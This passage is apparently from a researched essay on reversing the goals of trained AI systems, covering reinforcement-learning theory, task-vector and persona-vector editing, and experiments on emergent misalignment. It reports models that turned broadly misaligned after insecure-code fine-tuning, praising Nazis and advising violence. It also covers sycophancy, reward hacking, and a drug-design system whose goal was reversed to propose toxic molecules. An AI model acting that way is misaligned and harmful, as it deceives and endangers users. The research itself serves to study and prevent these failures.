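Designers accept the looser kind of merging because it leaves the system much less to learn. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, compares five ways of merging states in a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards. The paper reports that merging by value often leaves fewer states than merging by predictions. Its example is a small grid world with a counter and a colour, each with d possible settings. An agent that preserves optimal action values can ignore the counter, so the number of states grows in proportion to d rather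 than d². An agent that preserves only the best action and that action's value can also ignore the colour, so the number of states no longer depends on d.

The colour setting matters if somebody negates the rewards. Under the original rewards, the agent loses more reward for changing the colour when the current setting is higher, so after the negation it would gain more for changing it at higher settings. By then, an agent that kept the least information it could would have discarded the setting. Discarding it does no harm on the original task, since Walsh and colleagues prove that planning with either kind of merged states still finds the best policy for that task. An even looser method, which preserves only the best action and not its value, can fail at the original task as well.

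Walsh and colleagues also propose a remedy for designers who expect the task to change. They solve several example tasks, work out which features each one needs, and keep any feature that at least one task needs. If the examples included both cheering people up and spoiling parties, the robot would keep noticing the lamp. Walsh and colleagues warn that the method may drop a necessary feature when there are few examples or the new task is rare.

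### Re-scoring an old policy

Successor features are an attempt to separate what will happen from how much it is worth. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes them as splitting a value function into features that don't depend on the task and reward weights that do. The designer chooses some features, such as the number of smiles and the number of broken cups. For each state and action, the network learns ψ, the total of each feature it should expect if the agent takes that action and then follows its usual policy. A goal is a list of weights w, and the value of an action is

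Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w,

which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results.

If telling a joke will lead to 12 smiles and 1 broken cup, then ψ is (12, 1). Someone who gives each smile 1 point and each broken cup −3 points has the weights w = (1, −3) and values the joke at 12 − 3 = 9. Someone who doesn't mind about the cups can change the weights to (1, 0) and get 12, with no further training. Someone with the opposite goal to the first person can use −w and get −9.

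The −9 correctly measures how well the old policy would serve the new goal, but it doesn't show which new policy would be best. At the party, the smile-seeker's usual policy is to leave the alarm button alone, so the expected change in smiles from walking to the button is 0 in both s1 and s2. With a minus sign on w, turning off the music scores 2 in both states and walking to the button scores 0. The robot therefore turns off the music every time and gets only 2 in s2, where it could have had 5. This can happen even if it can see the lamp perfectly well, because the scores assume that it will return to its usual policy after one action.

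No other choice of usual policy would make one set of predictions serve both goals. In s2, walking to the button is the best first move for both the smile-seeker, which then leaves the button alone, and the saboteur, which then presses it. But putting a minus sign on two scores reverses their order. With one set of predictions, if the button scores higher than the music for one goal, it scores lower for the other, unless the two scores are tied.

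The saboteur can improve by relearning ψ. After the sign change, its new policy is to press the button whenever it is standing there. If it relearns ψ for this policy, walking to the button in s2 now leads to a change of −5 smiles, which the reversed weights score as 5, so it goes to the button. In a larger world it might need many rounds of relearning, and each one takes either more experience or a world model to practise in.

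The features limit the possible goals, just as a classifier's categories do. If the only features are smiles and broken cups, no choice of weights can penalise loud music.

### Training for many goals at once

Designers can avoid the problem of the old policy by training one network on a family of policies, one for each goal. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced a method of this kind, called the forward-backward representation, that also learns its own features. The agent explores without any reward and learns two functions. The backward function B turns each situation x into a list of numbers. The forward function F(s, a, z) turns a state s, an action a and a goal z into another list, where z is also a list of numbers.

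Training adjusts the two functions until multiplying F(s, a, z) by B(x) gives a good estimate of how much time the agent will spend in x if it takes action a in s and then follows the policy for goal z. (The estimate is relative to how common x was in training, and counts the near future more than the distant future.) When somebody finally supplies a reward r, the system needs only two steps:

1. It computes the goal vector z by averaging r(x) × B(x) over situations from its training.
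2. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z.

This works because F(s, a, z) · z is the value, for the reward r, of the policy that step 2 defines. A policy that always chooses the action with the highest value under that same policy is optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove that perfect training would therefore give the best policy for any reward, and that with imperfect training the loss is proportional to the error in the estimates.

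Negating the reward turns z into −z, which also changes the system's predictions, because F(s, a, −z) predicts the future under a different policy. If the robot walks to the button, the system predicts that it will then leave the button alone under the smile-seeker's goal and press it under the saboteur's. The system can therefore rank walking to the button first in s2 for both goals, which successor features for a single policy could not do.

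The researchers trained the system on goal vectors drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution. Such distributions are usually centred on zero, and if this one is, the system trains on every goal as often as on its opposite. To make an agent reach one place and avoid others, they added the B of the place to reach to the goal vector and subtracted the B of each place to avoid. They tested the method on mazes, the video game Ms. Pac-Man and a simulated robot arm.

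Similar methods now control more complicated bodies. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes a system that controls humanoid robots. The system learned without rewards, both by moving in a simulator and from unlabelled recordings of movement. A user can then ask it to copy a movement or maximise a new reward without training it further. The method also keeps the robot's policies close to recordings of human motion, which presumably makes the robot less suited to goals that require movements people never make.

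*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports competitive results with a simpler way of learning features. The network learns to predict its own representation of the next moment, with a penalty that keeps the features from all becoming alike. Learning these features doesn't require specifying a goal. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improved performance by using more expressive networks for the forward and backward functions. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) reports that these systems usually assume the agent can see the full state of its environment, and tries to relax this assumption, which would rarely hold for a robot at a real party.

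Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that lists of a fixed length can't capture every reward, and that the system treats a reward as zero if it is uncorrelated with B. For Ms. Pac-Man, they trained B only on the player's position, so the system could pursue any reward that depended on position, but no others. This saved effort but limited the goals anyone could later give the system.

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that, to be exact for every reward, each list needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of a state and an action. The party has four situations (two at the door and two at the button) with two actions each, so its lists need at least eight numbers. A robot with continuous movements would need infinitely many. If the lists are shorter, the estimated values for some rewards will be wrong by an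 arbitrarily large amount. The proof doesn't show that anyone would want to use those rewards, so although the method can't be guaranteed to work for every goal, how well it works for ordinary ones remains an open question.

Zheng and colleagues also doubt that training settles on the right answer, because F and the policies depend on each other. Their alternative learns predictions only for the fixed policy that gathered the data, then improves on that policy by a single step for any given reward. Across ten simulated domains, it did 24% better on average than the original method on rewards it had not trained for.

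This result is surprising because predictions for one fixed policy can't rank the button first for both goals in s2. Suppose the data come from a robot that presses the button half the time. Walking to the button then changes the number of smiles by an average of −2.5. With the reversed goal this scores 2.5, which beats the 2 for turning off the music, so the saboteur correctly goes to the button. But the smile-seeker compares −2.5 with −2 and turns off the music, when it could have walked to the button and left it alone. Perhaps the benchmark tasks seldom require this kind of foresight, or perhaps errors in training the fuller method outweigh the benefit of foresight. Testing both systems on each goal and its exact opposite could help settle which.

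### A world model can have the goal built in

A system with a world model and a planner may still be unable to switch goals. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for a wide range of things, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. In some systems, the old goal determined which aspects the model captured, so it may lack information that a new goal requires.

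Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a system with limited capacity shouldn't use it to predict things that won't affect its plans. They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both give the same result when the agent adds the next reward to the expected value of what follows. A smile-seeker that never presses the button could have a model in which the alarm makes no noise, and this model would be value equivalent to an accurate one for the smile-seeker's own policy.

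As designers add more policies and value functions, fewer models pass the test, until only the true one is left. In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, a complete table of transitions contains 1,900 independent probabilities. Grimm and colleagues prove a formula showing that a model that is right for five sufficiently different policies and ten sufficiently different value functions can still vary in at most 1,000 independent ways. With twenty such value functions, it can't vary at all. Training for more goals is one way to add both policies and value functions.

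If a model correctly predicts a policy's rewards and values, flipping the sign of its predictions gives that policy's correct rewards and values under the opposite goal. But a system pursuing the opposite goal would follow a different policy, and the model may be wrong about where that policy leads.

MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, has a model of roughly this kind. Its training compares the model's predictions of rewards, values and MuZero's own moves with what happened in play, but does not train the model to predict the next screen or board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest assumption, training with a slightly simplified version of MuZero's objective makes the model value equivalent for the policy that gathered the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such a model can predict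 values correctly even when it is wrong about what the agent will see.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurate these models are for unfamiliar behaviour. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play Breakout. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the rewards that would follow. Models from early in training also estimated poorly how well the same agents' later, better policies would perform, at least in the first two games.

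MuZero normally guides its search with a learned policy, which suggests promising moves, and a learned value function. When He and colleagues removed both and let the planner search freely with its learned model, it failed completely at landing the spacecraft and at Breakout. It had some success with the pole but did much worse than a planner that used the true rules. The researchers suspect that the learned policy normally helps by keeping the search among actions where the model is accurate.

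"What Model Does MuZero Learn?" did not test a reversed goal, but its results suggest what would happen if an engineer negated the rewards that MuZero's model predicts, which would be easy to do. The planner would have to search among action sequences that the old policy avoided, where the model is least reliable, and the learned policy would keep suggesting moves that suit the old goal. Although MuZero has a world model and a planner, it would probably pursue a new goal poorly without more training.

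Engineers can make a model less dependent on the goal by giving it more to predict. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds a penalty when the model's predicted internal state differs from the one the network computes after the move. He and colleagues suggest that this kind of training might help a model generalise when data are scarce, but they leave this for others to test.

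### Agents that already serve many goals

Designers may not need to train a world model separately if they train an agent on enough different goals. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that an observer can recover a model of the environment from an agent's policy if the agent is good at enough goals that take several steps. The theorem applies to any architecture.

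Their proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an observer gives an agent this goal: either raise your left hand and then get smiles from at most k of your next 100 jokes, or raise your right hand and then get smiles from more than k. A competent agent raises the hand that goes with the more likely outcome. If each joke works with a probability of 0.7, the agent will switch from right to left when k reaches about 70. The observer can therefore learn the probability by varying k and watching only which hand the agent raises. Repeating this for other actions and outcomes gives a complete model of the environment.

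The accuracy depends on how good the agent is. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle, and let δ be how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so that δ = 0.1 means it succeeds at least 90% as often. For an event with probability P, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this comes to about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and about 0.05 for goals of up to 201. Rare events can still be missed, because a small absolute error may be many times their probability. This could happen with a fire alarm that hardly anybody presses.

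Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, and shows that a smaller set of goals is enough.

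If an agent's policy contains an accurate model, then in principle someone could extract the model, attach a planner and pursue any goal that can be stated in terms of the model's states, including the opposite of what the agent usually does. This supports the replacement claim, but only for agents that already accept many goals. The theorem can't show that a robot trained only to seek smiles has learned about the alarm. *General agents contain world models* also proves that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needn't have learned a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows the agent has the information, but not that it uses the information to plan.

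### Where pretrained language models fall

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, without being rewarded for reaching one particular outcome. The collection includes manuals by alarm engineers, reports by firefighters and stories about people who ruin parties. To predict all of them well, the model has to distinguish a connected alarm from a disconnected one, even though a system that only sought smiles could ignore the difference. In this respect, pretraining is more like training for many goals than like training a game-player on its score.

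Zheng and colleagues also describe the reward given to a forward-backward system as a kind of prompt, to which the system immediately responds with suitable behaviour. With a language model, the user writes the goal in words. Neither system needs new weights to switch goals, so both have some of what Millidge calls orthogonality at runtime.

The range of goals is limited, however. One of Millidge's readers suggested that these models are good at pursuing any goal that would be plausible in their training data, which covers most goals a human might have. That would include spoiling a party, but it might not include an intricate goal that nobody has written about, even if the model could recognise whether somebody had achieved it. Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem may explain why training on many simple tasks can prepare a model for tasks it has never seen, but that doesn't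 show that any particular language model meets the theorem's conditions.

Developers then usually train the model further with rewards, for example for helpful answers or correct solutions. This training has the drawback that Millidge described, because it doesn't reward the model for keeping what only other goals require. But it starts from a network that already has broad knowledge, whereas the smile-seeking robot learned everything from its one reward. The same reader guessed that some of the flexibility survives, which researchers can test by reversing a trained model's goal.

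A language model that acts over many steps can also lose information without any change to its weights, because it often has to compress a long record of what it has seen and done. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes judging a compressed record by how well a fixed agent performs with it, without requiring the record to preserve a model of the environment. If the agent's job is to keep guests happy, its notes may leave out whether the fire alarm is connected. If somebody then told it to spoil the party, it would know a lot about fire alarms in general but have no record of whether this one was connected.

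## What happened when the goals of trained systems were reversed?

Researchers have reversed the goals of real systems as well as imaginary ones. Some flipped the sign of the training signal and trained a network on the result. Others edited a trained network, changing either its weights or its internal activity while it ran. Editing tests the replacement claim more directly, because reversing the training signal may only show that a fresh network could have learned either goal.

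Reversing a goal also takes more than removing it. In the three rooms, an agent that no longer cares about smiles picks a door at random, so it still enters the room with the most smiling a third of the time, whereas an agent with the opposite goal never enters it. One test for each experiment is therefore whether the system ended up worse at its old goal than an indifferent system would be.

### The 2019 sign error

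Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe an accidental reversal in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. Paid labellers read four possible continuations of a passage and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used its scores to train GPT-2. About 5,000 of these choices were enough to produce text that labellers preferred to the original model's for 88% of passages.

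Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest giving labellers a way to stop a run, like the cord that Toyota's workers can pull to stop the production line. Presumably the labellers were still rating the output during training, and each very low rating made similar text more likely.

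A tendency that persists whatever passage the model starts from is reasonable evidence of a goal. But the model learned to write sexual content, which the labellers' instructions had put at the bottom of their scale, rather than gloomy text, which most people would say is the opposite of cheerful writing. As with the thousand rooms, putting a minus sign on the classifier's score makes a system pursue whatever the classifier scores lowest.

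### Why the text stayed fluent

Flipping the reward would usually have produced incoherent text. The labellers judged style, so the researchers relied on a separate penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The full reward for a continuation was

R = r − β log(π / ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model would hardly ever have written something, ρ is tiny, and a model that now writes it often pays a large penalty.

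The bug also flipped the sign of this penalty. Ziegler and colleagues don't print the faulty code, but the formula suggests why the text stayed fluent after two flips. A minus sign in front of the whole of R reverses both the score and the penalty, so the model would earn more by departing from normal text. A second minus sign on the penalty cancels the first one there, so only the score stays reversed.

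| Continuation | Score | Penalty | R as intended | All of R reversed | Only the score reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Offensive and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Random words | −1 | 6 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

The intended reward, R, is highest for cheerful text. Reversing the sign of all of R makes it highest for random words, while reversing only the sign of the score makes it highest for offensive but fluent text.

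For a fixed penalty strength β, the best possible policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), where ρ is its probability under the original model and r is its score. Reversing the score changes this to ρ × e^(−r/β). Suppose β is 1 and the original model is equally likely to write two continuations, which score 2 and −2. The intended goal makes the first about 55 times as likely as the second, and the reversed goal reverses that ratio. Random words that the original model was a billion times less likely to write would need an advantage of about 21 points to become as likely as either continuation. Both formulas contain ρ, which reflects what the original model had learned about grammar and storytelling.

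The labellers' standards stayed the same, and the bug changed only what training did with their judgements. The reward model and the language model were separate networks, so changing the language model's goal didn't directly change the weights that scored its writing. The researchers had tried several times to combine the two but failed, because they had at most 60,000 labelled examples for the reward model and two million practice texts for the language model. In a combined network, training towards the reversed goal might have damaged its ability to score writing.

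The accident is good evidence that the same human judgements can train a model towards a goal or against it. It is weaker evidence about replacing an existing goal, because the method starts from an ordinary language model, not one already trained to write cheerfully. Ziegler and colleagues also do not report testing whether the final model could still tell cheerful passages from unpleasant ones.

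*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) explains that developers still often add such a penalty to preserve fluency and variety, so anyone who reversed only the score could expect fluent results too.

The training signal can also be reversed for a single answer. During training, each answer has an advantage, a number that is positive if training should make the answer more common and negative if it should make it rarer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a small error in the reward model can flip this sign, so that training discourages a good answer or encourages a bad one. The paper's method calculates how far the reward model's weights would have to move to flip the sign, and uses this distance to set how much each answer counts in training. In its experiments,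 this prevented the model from gaming its reward. Scattered errors like these are unlikely to give a model the opposite goal, because they reverse the training signal for only some answers.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how a company deliberately reversed the goal of its drug-design system. The company kept the system's toxicity predictor but rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. The system then proposed molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), nobody made any of these molecules, so the exercise did not test the predictions.

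### Subtracting what a network has learned

An engineer can also try to reverse a training run after it is over. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, start with a pretrained model whose weights are θ_pre and fine-tune a copy on some task, which gives the weights θ_ft. The difference between them is the task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre.

They then edit the original model by adding a multiple of this vector:

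θ_new = θ_pre + λτ.

If λ is 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. If λ is negative, every weight moves in the opposite direction from its change in fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, setting λ to −1 lowers it to 0.26. Ilharco and colleagues call this negation. It needs no further training once a model has been fine-tuned to show the behaviour to be subtracted.

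One experiment in the paper used GPT-2 and a collection of toxic internet comments. It measured how often each version of the model wrote something toxic, and its perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Version of GPT-2 | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
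| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0% | over 10 billion |

The last row shows the result of reversing another training signal. This model had no penalty like OpenAI's to keep its output close to normal text, and it stopped writing toxic comments because it could no longer write anything sensible. Subtracting the task vector worked much better and raised perplexity by only half a point.

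The edited model also wrote fewer toxic comments than the original, so the subtraction did more than undo the fine-tuning. But a low rate of toxic comments doesn't show that the model had acquired an opposite goal, such as calming people down, since a model that wrote only about the weather would do just as well on this measure. Ilharco and colleagues didn't report whether the edited model could still recognise a toxic comment written by someone else.

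The researchers also subtracted recognition skills from CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. They made task vectors for eight skills, such as identifying cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. In the largest version of CLIP, subtraction lowered average accuracy on these tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount, but lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks only to 60.9%, so the larger loss depended on the direction of the edit.

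The edited CLIP still did better than chance, since random guessing on these eight tasks would average roughly 5%. The opposite of a good classifier would reliably avoid the right answer and score close to zero, and it would have to recognise a car in order to avoid naming it. Subtraction made the model less able to recognise cars, so it damaged the ability an engineer would want to keep while changing the goal.

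Later work mostly treats negation as a way of removing an ability. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) says the resulting model performs badly on the chosen tasks and roughly keeps its accuracy on others. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) compares methods by how far they can lower accuracy on a target task while keeping at least 95% of performance on a control task. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains negation intuitively as moving a model away from a capability, but warns that weights interact in ways that simple addition and subtraction don't capture. Even without those interactions, moving a model away from one ability doesn't determine what it will do instead.

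### Does subtracting a trait produce the opposite trait?

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) tested this directly in *Personality Vector*, using the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. For each of the five traits, they fine-tuned one copy of a language model on conversations showing a high level of the trait and another on conversations showing a low level. From each of the ten copies they obtained a weight vector like those of Ilharco and colleagues. To measure personality, they interviewed the models and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 5.

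Adding a larger multiple of a vector produced a stronger trait. Depending on the vector and its strength, the agreeableness score could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 4.9. The models' ability to follow instructions stayed stable when the researchers added one vector, but dropped when they combined several at a high total strength.

Sun and colleagues then subtracted each vector from the original model, which required no retraining. The scores moved towards the opposite trait. This is more than suppression, since a score of 1 for extraversion describes an introvert rather than somebody without a personality. But the models became worse at general conversation. The experiment measured the model's own personality, so it doesn't show whether a model that had become disagreeable could still recognise agreeable people.

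The fine-tuned models' scores also show why subtraction may be a poor substitute for training on the opposite trait. The original model scored 4.24 for agreeableness. Fine-tuning on agreeable conversations raised this by only 0.45, to 4.69, while fine-tuning on disagreeable ones lowered it by 2.91, to 1.33. If scores changed in proportion to the weights, subtracting the agreeable vector would lower the score to about 3.8, which is still fairly agreeable. The relationship may not be proportional, particularly near the top of the scale. But a model that is already agreeable has little to learn from agreeable conversations, so the resulting vector may contain little information about how to be disagreeable.

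There is more encouraging evidence that weight vectors can change a model's behaviour without changing its knowledge, though it comes from adding vectors rather than reversing them. In *Knowledge is Not Enough*, Tang, Wang and Zhang (2026) first taught a model new facts by fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to use them. The two sets of weight changes were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost no direction in common. They saved the second set as a "skill vector" and added it to models that had learned different facts. Accuracy on questions about a newly learned passage rose from 39.7% to 56.9%. A vector trained only on tools for finding information about films raised average success with 20 other kinds of software tool from 21.9% to 32.2%.

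Any two unrelated directions are likely to be nearly orthogonal in a network with billions of weights, so near-orthogonality alone proves little. The successful transfers are better evidence, as is a comparison in which two separate rounds of learning facts changed the weights in noticeably similar directions. But Tang and colleagues studied a skill in using facts rather than a goal, tested only one family of models, and did not try subtracting a vector. We therefore cannot infer from their work that a goal vector could be separated as cleanly from a network's knowledge.

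### The network that looked for cheese

An engineer can change a network's activity while it runs instead of permanently altering its weights. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), using a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

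About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, each a grid of units roughly matching the maze, whose activity followed the position of the cheese. Without retraining the network, they picked a square and raised the activity of the matching unit in one channel. This changed only one of the 32,768 units at that stage, but the agent often walked to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese. The method worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, and changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

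The experiment demonstrates control over the network, which Mini and colleagues describe as retargeting its goal, but the edit could also be described as giving the network a false belief. When they copied the activity of the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place, the network behaved as if the cheese were in that place. This changed its most likely move at 40% of the junctions where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, compared with 11% when they copied from a maze with the cheese in the same place. On this reading, the network's goal was still to reach the cheese, and the edit changed its classifier's output about where the cheese was. The replacement claim requires the reverse, a different goal with the same classifier output.

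Their attempts to weaken and strengthen the goal have a similar difficulty. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined closely, the network behaved as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its old position. The researchers conclude that subtraction probably removes the network's ability to detect cheese at a particular spot, though this didn't explain the results in every maze.

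Adding the cheese vector had no effect on how often the network went for the cheese. The researchers also made a vector for the top right corner, which had the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network any less likely to go there. If either vector had worked like the minus sign in the three rooms, adding it would have made the network seek the target more, and subtracting it would have made the network avoid the target. None of the edits they describe made the network avoid cheese. One could test for avoidance by placing cheese beside the shortest route to the corner and seeing whether the network took a longer route.

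### Persona vectors

Language models have since become the main subject of this kind of editing. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes as a way to control a model's character without retraining it. The method starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It collects the model's internal activity when the model shows the trait and when it doesn't, and averages each group. The persona vector v is the difference between the averages:

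v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

While the model is writing, an engineer adds αv to its activity. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it.

A model that flatters people about their poems, business plans and medical theories brings about much the same result in varied situations, so its trait resembles a goal, though it isn't quite one. Developers want to suppress such traits because fine-tuning can introduce them by accident, sometimes in areas far from the subject of the training, as in emergent misalignment.

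*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) measured how well suppression works. Before any fine-tuning, the models showed the chosen traits in 4% to 34% of their answers, and fine-tuning on examples raised this to between 89% and 100%. Subtracting the persona vector from the original models while they wrote brought every trait below 6%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except when the researchers tried to stop a Llama model from making things up, where it fell to 40% at the strongest setting.

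The same paper tested preventative steering, which applies the persona vector during fine-tuning so that training builds less of the trait into the weights. Coherence stayed level, but the method only partly suppressed the trait. The two methods can't be compared directly because the subtraction was done on models that hardly had the trait to begin with. Each result also comes from a single run.

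These percentages can't distinguish suppression from reversal. A model that never flatters anyone and a contrarian model that tells every user they are wrong both score near 0%. One could separate them by having users state something true and counting how often the model disagrees. The two-ended personality scale that Sun and colleagues used distinguishes suppression from reversal better. The textbook describes a later method that extracts two persona vectors for each of the Big Five traits, one for each end, which would be unnecessary if negating one reliably gave the other.

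*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that a map is a better metaphor for traits than a set of sliders. A slider would give every trait an opposite at the other end, but on a map there may be nothing in particular in the opposite direction. The paper found that models showed some traits by default, that steering could bring out others, and that some resisted the standard method. Two traits that each responded to steering could also interfere with each other when the researchers combined them. The paper leaves open whether one model's map applies to another model, or to the same model after more fine-tuning.

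Steering a finished network also can't always do what retraining can. In most language models, each block takes an input x, calculates F(x) from it, and passes on the sum x + F(x). *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that fine-tuning the block can change F(x) but not x, while steering after the block changes the whole sum. Reversing only what the block adds would give x − F(x). Fine-tuning could do this, but steering in general could not, because it would treat x and F(x) in the same way. In the paper's experiments, training both kinds of change together gave better results than either could reach alone.

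### What steering does to a model's abilities

How much steering harms a model's other abilities depends on the model. *Persona Matters* (2026) steered models towards various traits while they wrote short answers to school questions, then had GPT-5.2 mark the answers. In a model with 4 billion weights, the average mark changed by 0.172, and nearly every trait had a statistically significant effect. In a model with 32 billion weights, it changed by 0.021, and no trait had a significant effect. Marks for literary analysis changed more than marks for factual science, perhaps because a question about a character's motives leaves more room for personality than one about cell membranes. The larger model may be more robust, or the steering may have been too weak.

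The damage to a model's other abilities also depends on where the engineer intervenes. *Steering at the Source* (2026) changed only the output of a few attention heads that seem to control style. For ordinary personality traits, this did less damage to general knowledge, fluency and instruction-following than broader methods did. For harmful personas, it still preserved fluency best, but broader methods sometimes did less damage to knowledge and instruction-following. The paper concludes that harmful responses come partly from the same circuits as factual reasoning. If so, an engineer might be able to change a model's tone almost independently of what it knows, but would have more trouble doing the same with its tendency to give harmful responses.

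One way to limit the damage is to steer only when the trait matters. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a system that chooses the strength of each persona vector to suit the conversation. Models using it scored the same or slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on a test of truthfulness. But the system chose strengths close to zero on MMLU, so those scores show that it can recognise when not to steer. They are little evidence of how much knowledge a model retains under strong steering.

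*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) uses a stricter procedure. It warns that badly chosen steering can harm a model's reasoning, and it tests the model on knowledge and science questions under the same steering settings as the writing tasks. These questions measure only general ability, so a model could answer every chemistry question correctly and still have lost the ability to tell flattery from honest praise.

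## Does changing one goal change other behaviour or recognition?

Suppose an engineer reverses a robot's goal about smiles so that it tries to prevent them, and the robot also starts breaking cups. If it still scores faces and cups the same way, the change has spread from one goal to another. If the robot instead leaves the cups alone but gives low scores to faces it used to recognise as smiling, the change of goal has damaged the classifier. Only the second case contradicts the idea that a goal can change while the classifier stays fixed. The first case shows a limit on how precisely an engineer can choose a goal, because an engineer who wanted the robot to prevent smiles and still be careful with cups didn't get that.

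Most of the evidence about the first kind of spread comes from language models that researchers trained to do one bad thing.

### Insecure code and its side effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for help with Python, each followed by a reply containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the reply didn't mention. After this training, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.

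Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither control made models broadly misaligned. Since the second contained the same code as the original data, the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that adding a flaw implies malice when it is done secretly, but not when the user asked for it.

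Later work found that the second control can also produce misaligned answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the requested insecure code and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they surrounded the same questions with text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

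They found a larger effect of this kind when they mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which resembled the training data.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mix | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, Python-string prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
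| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

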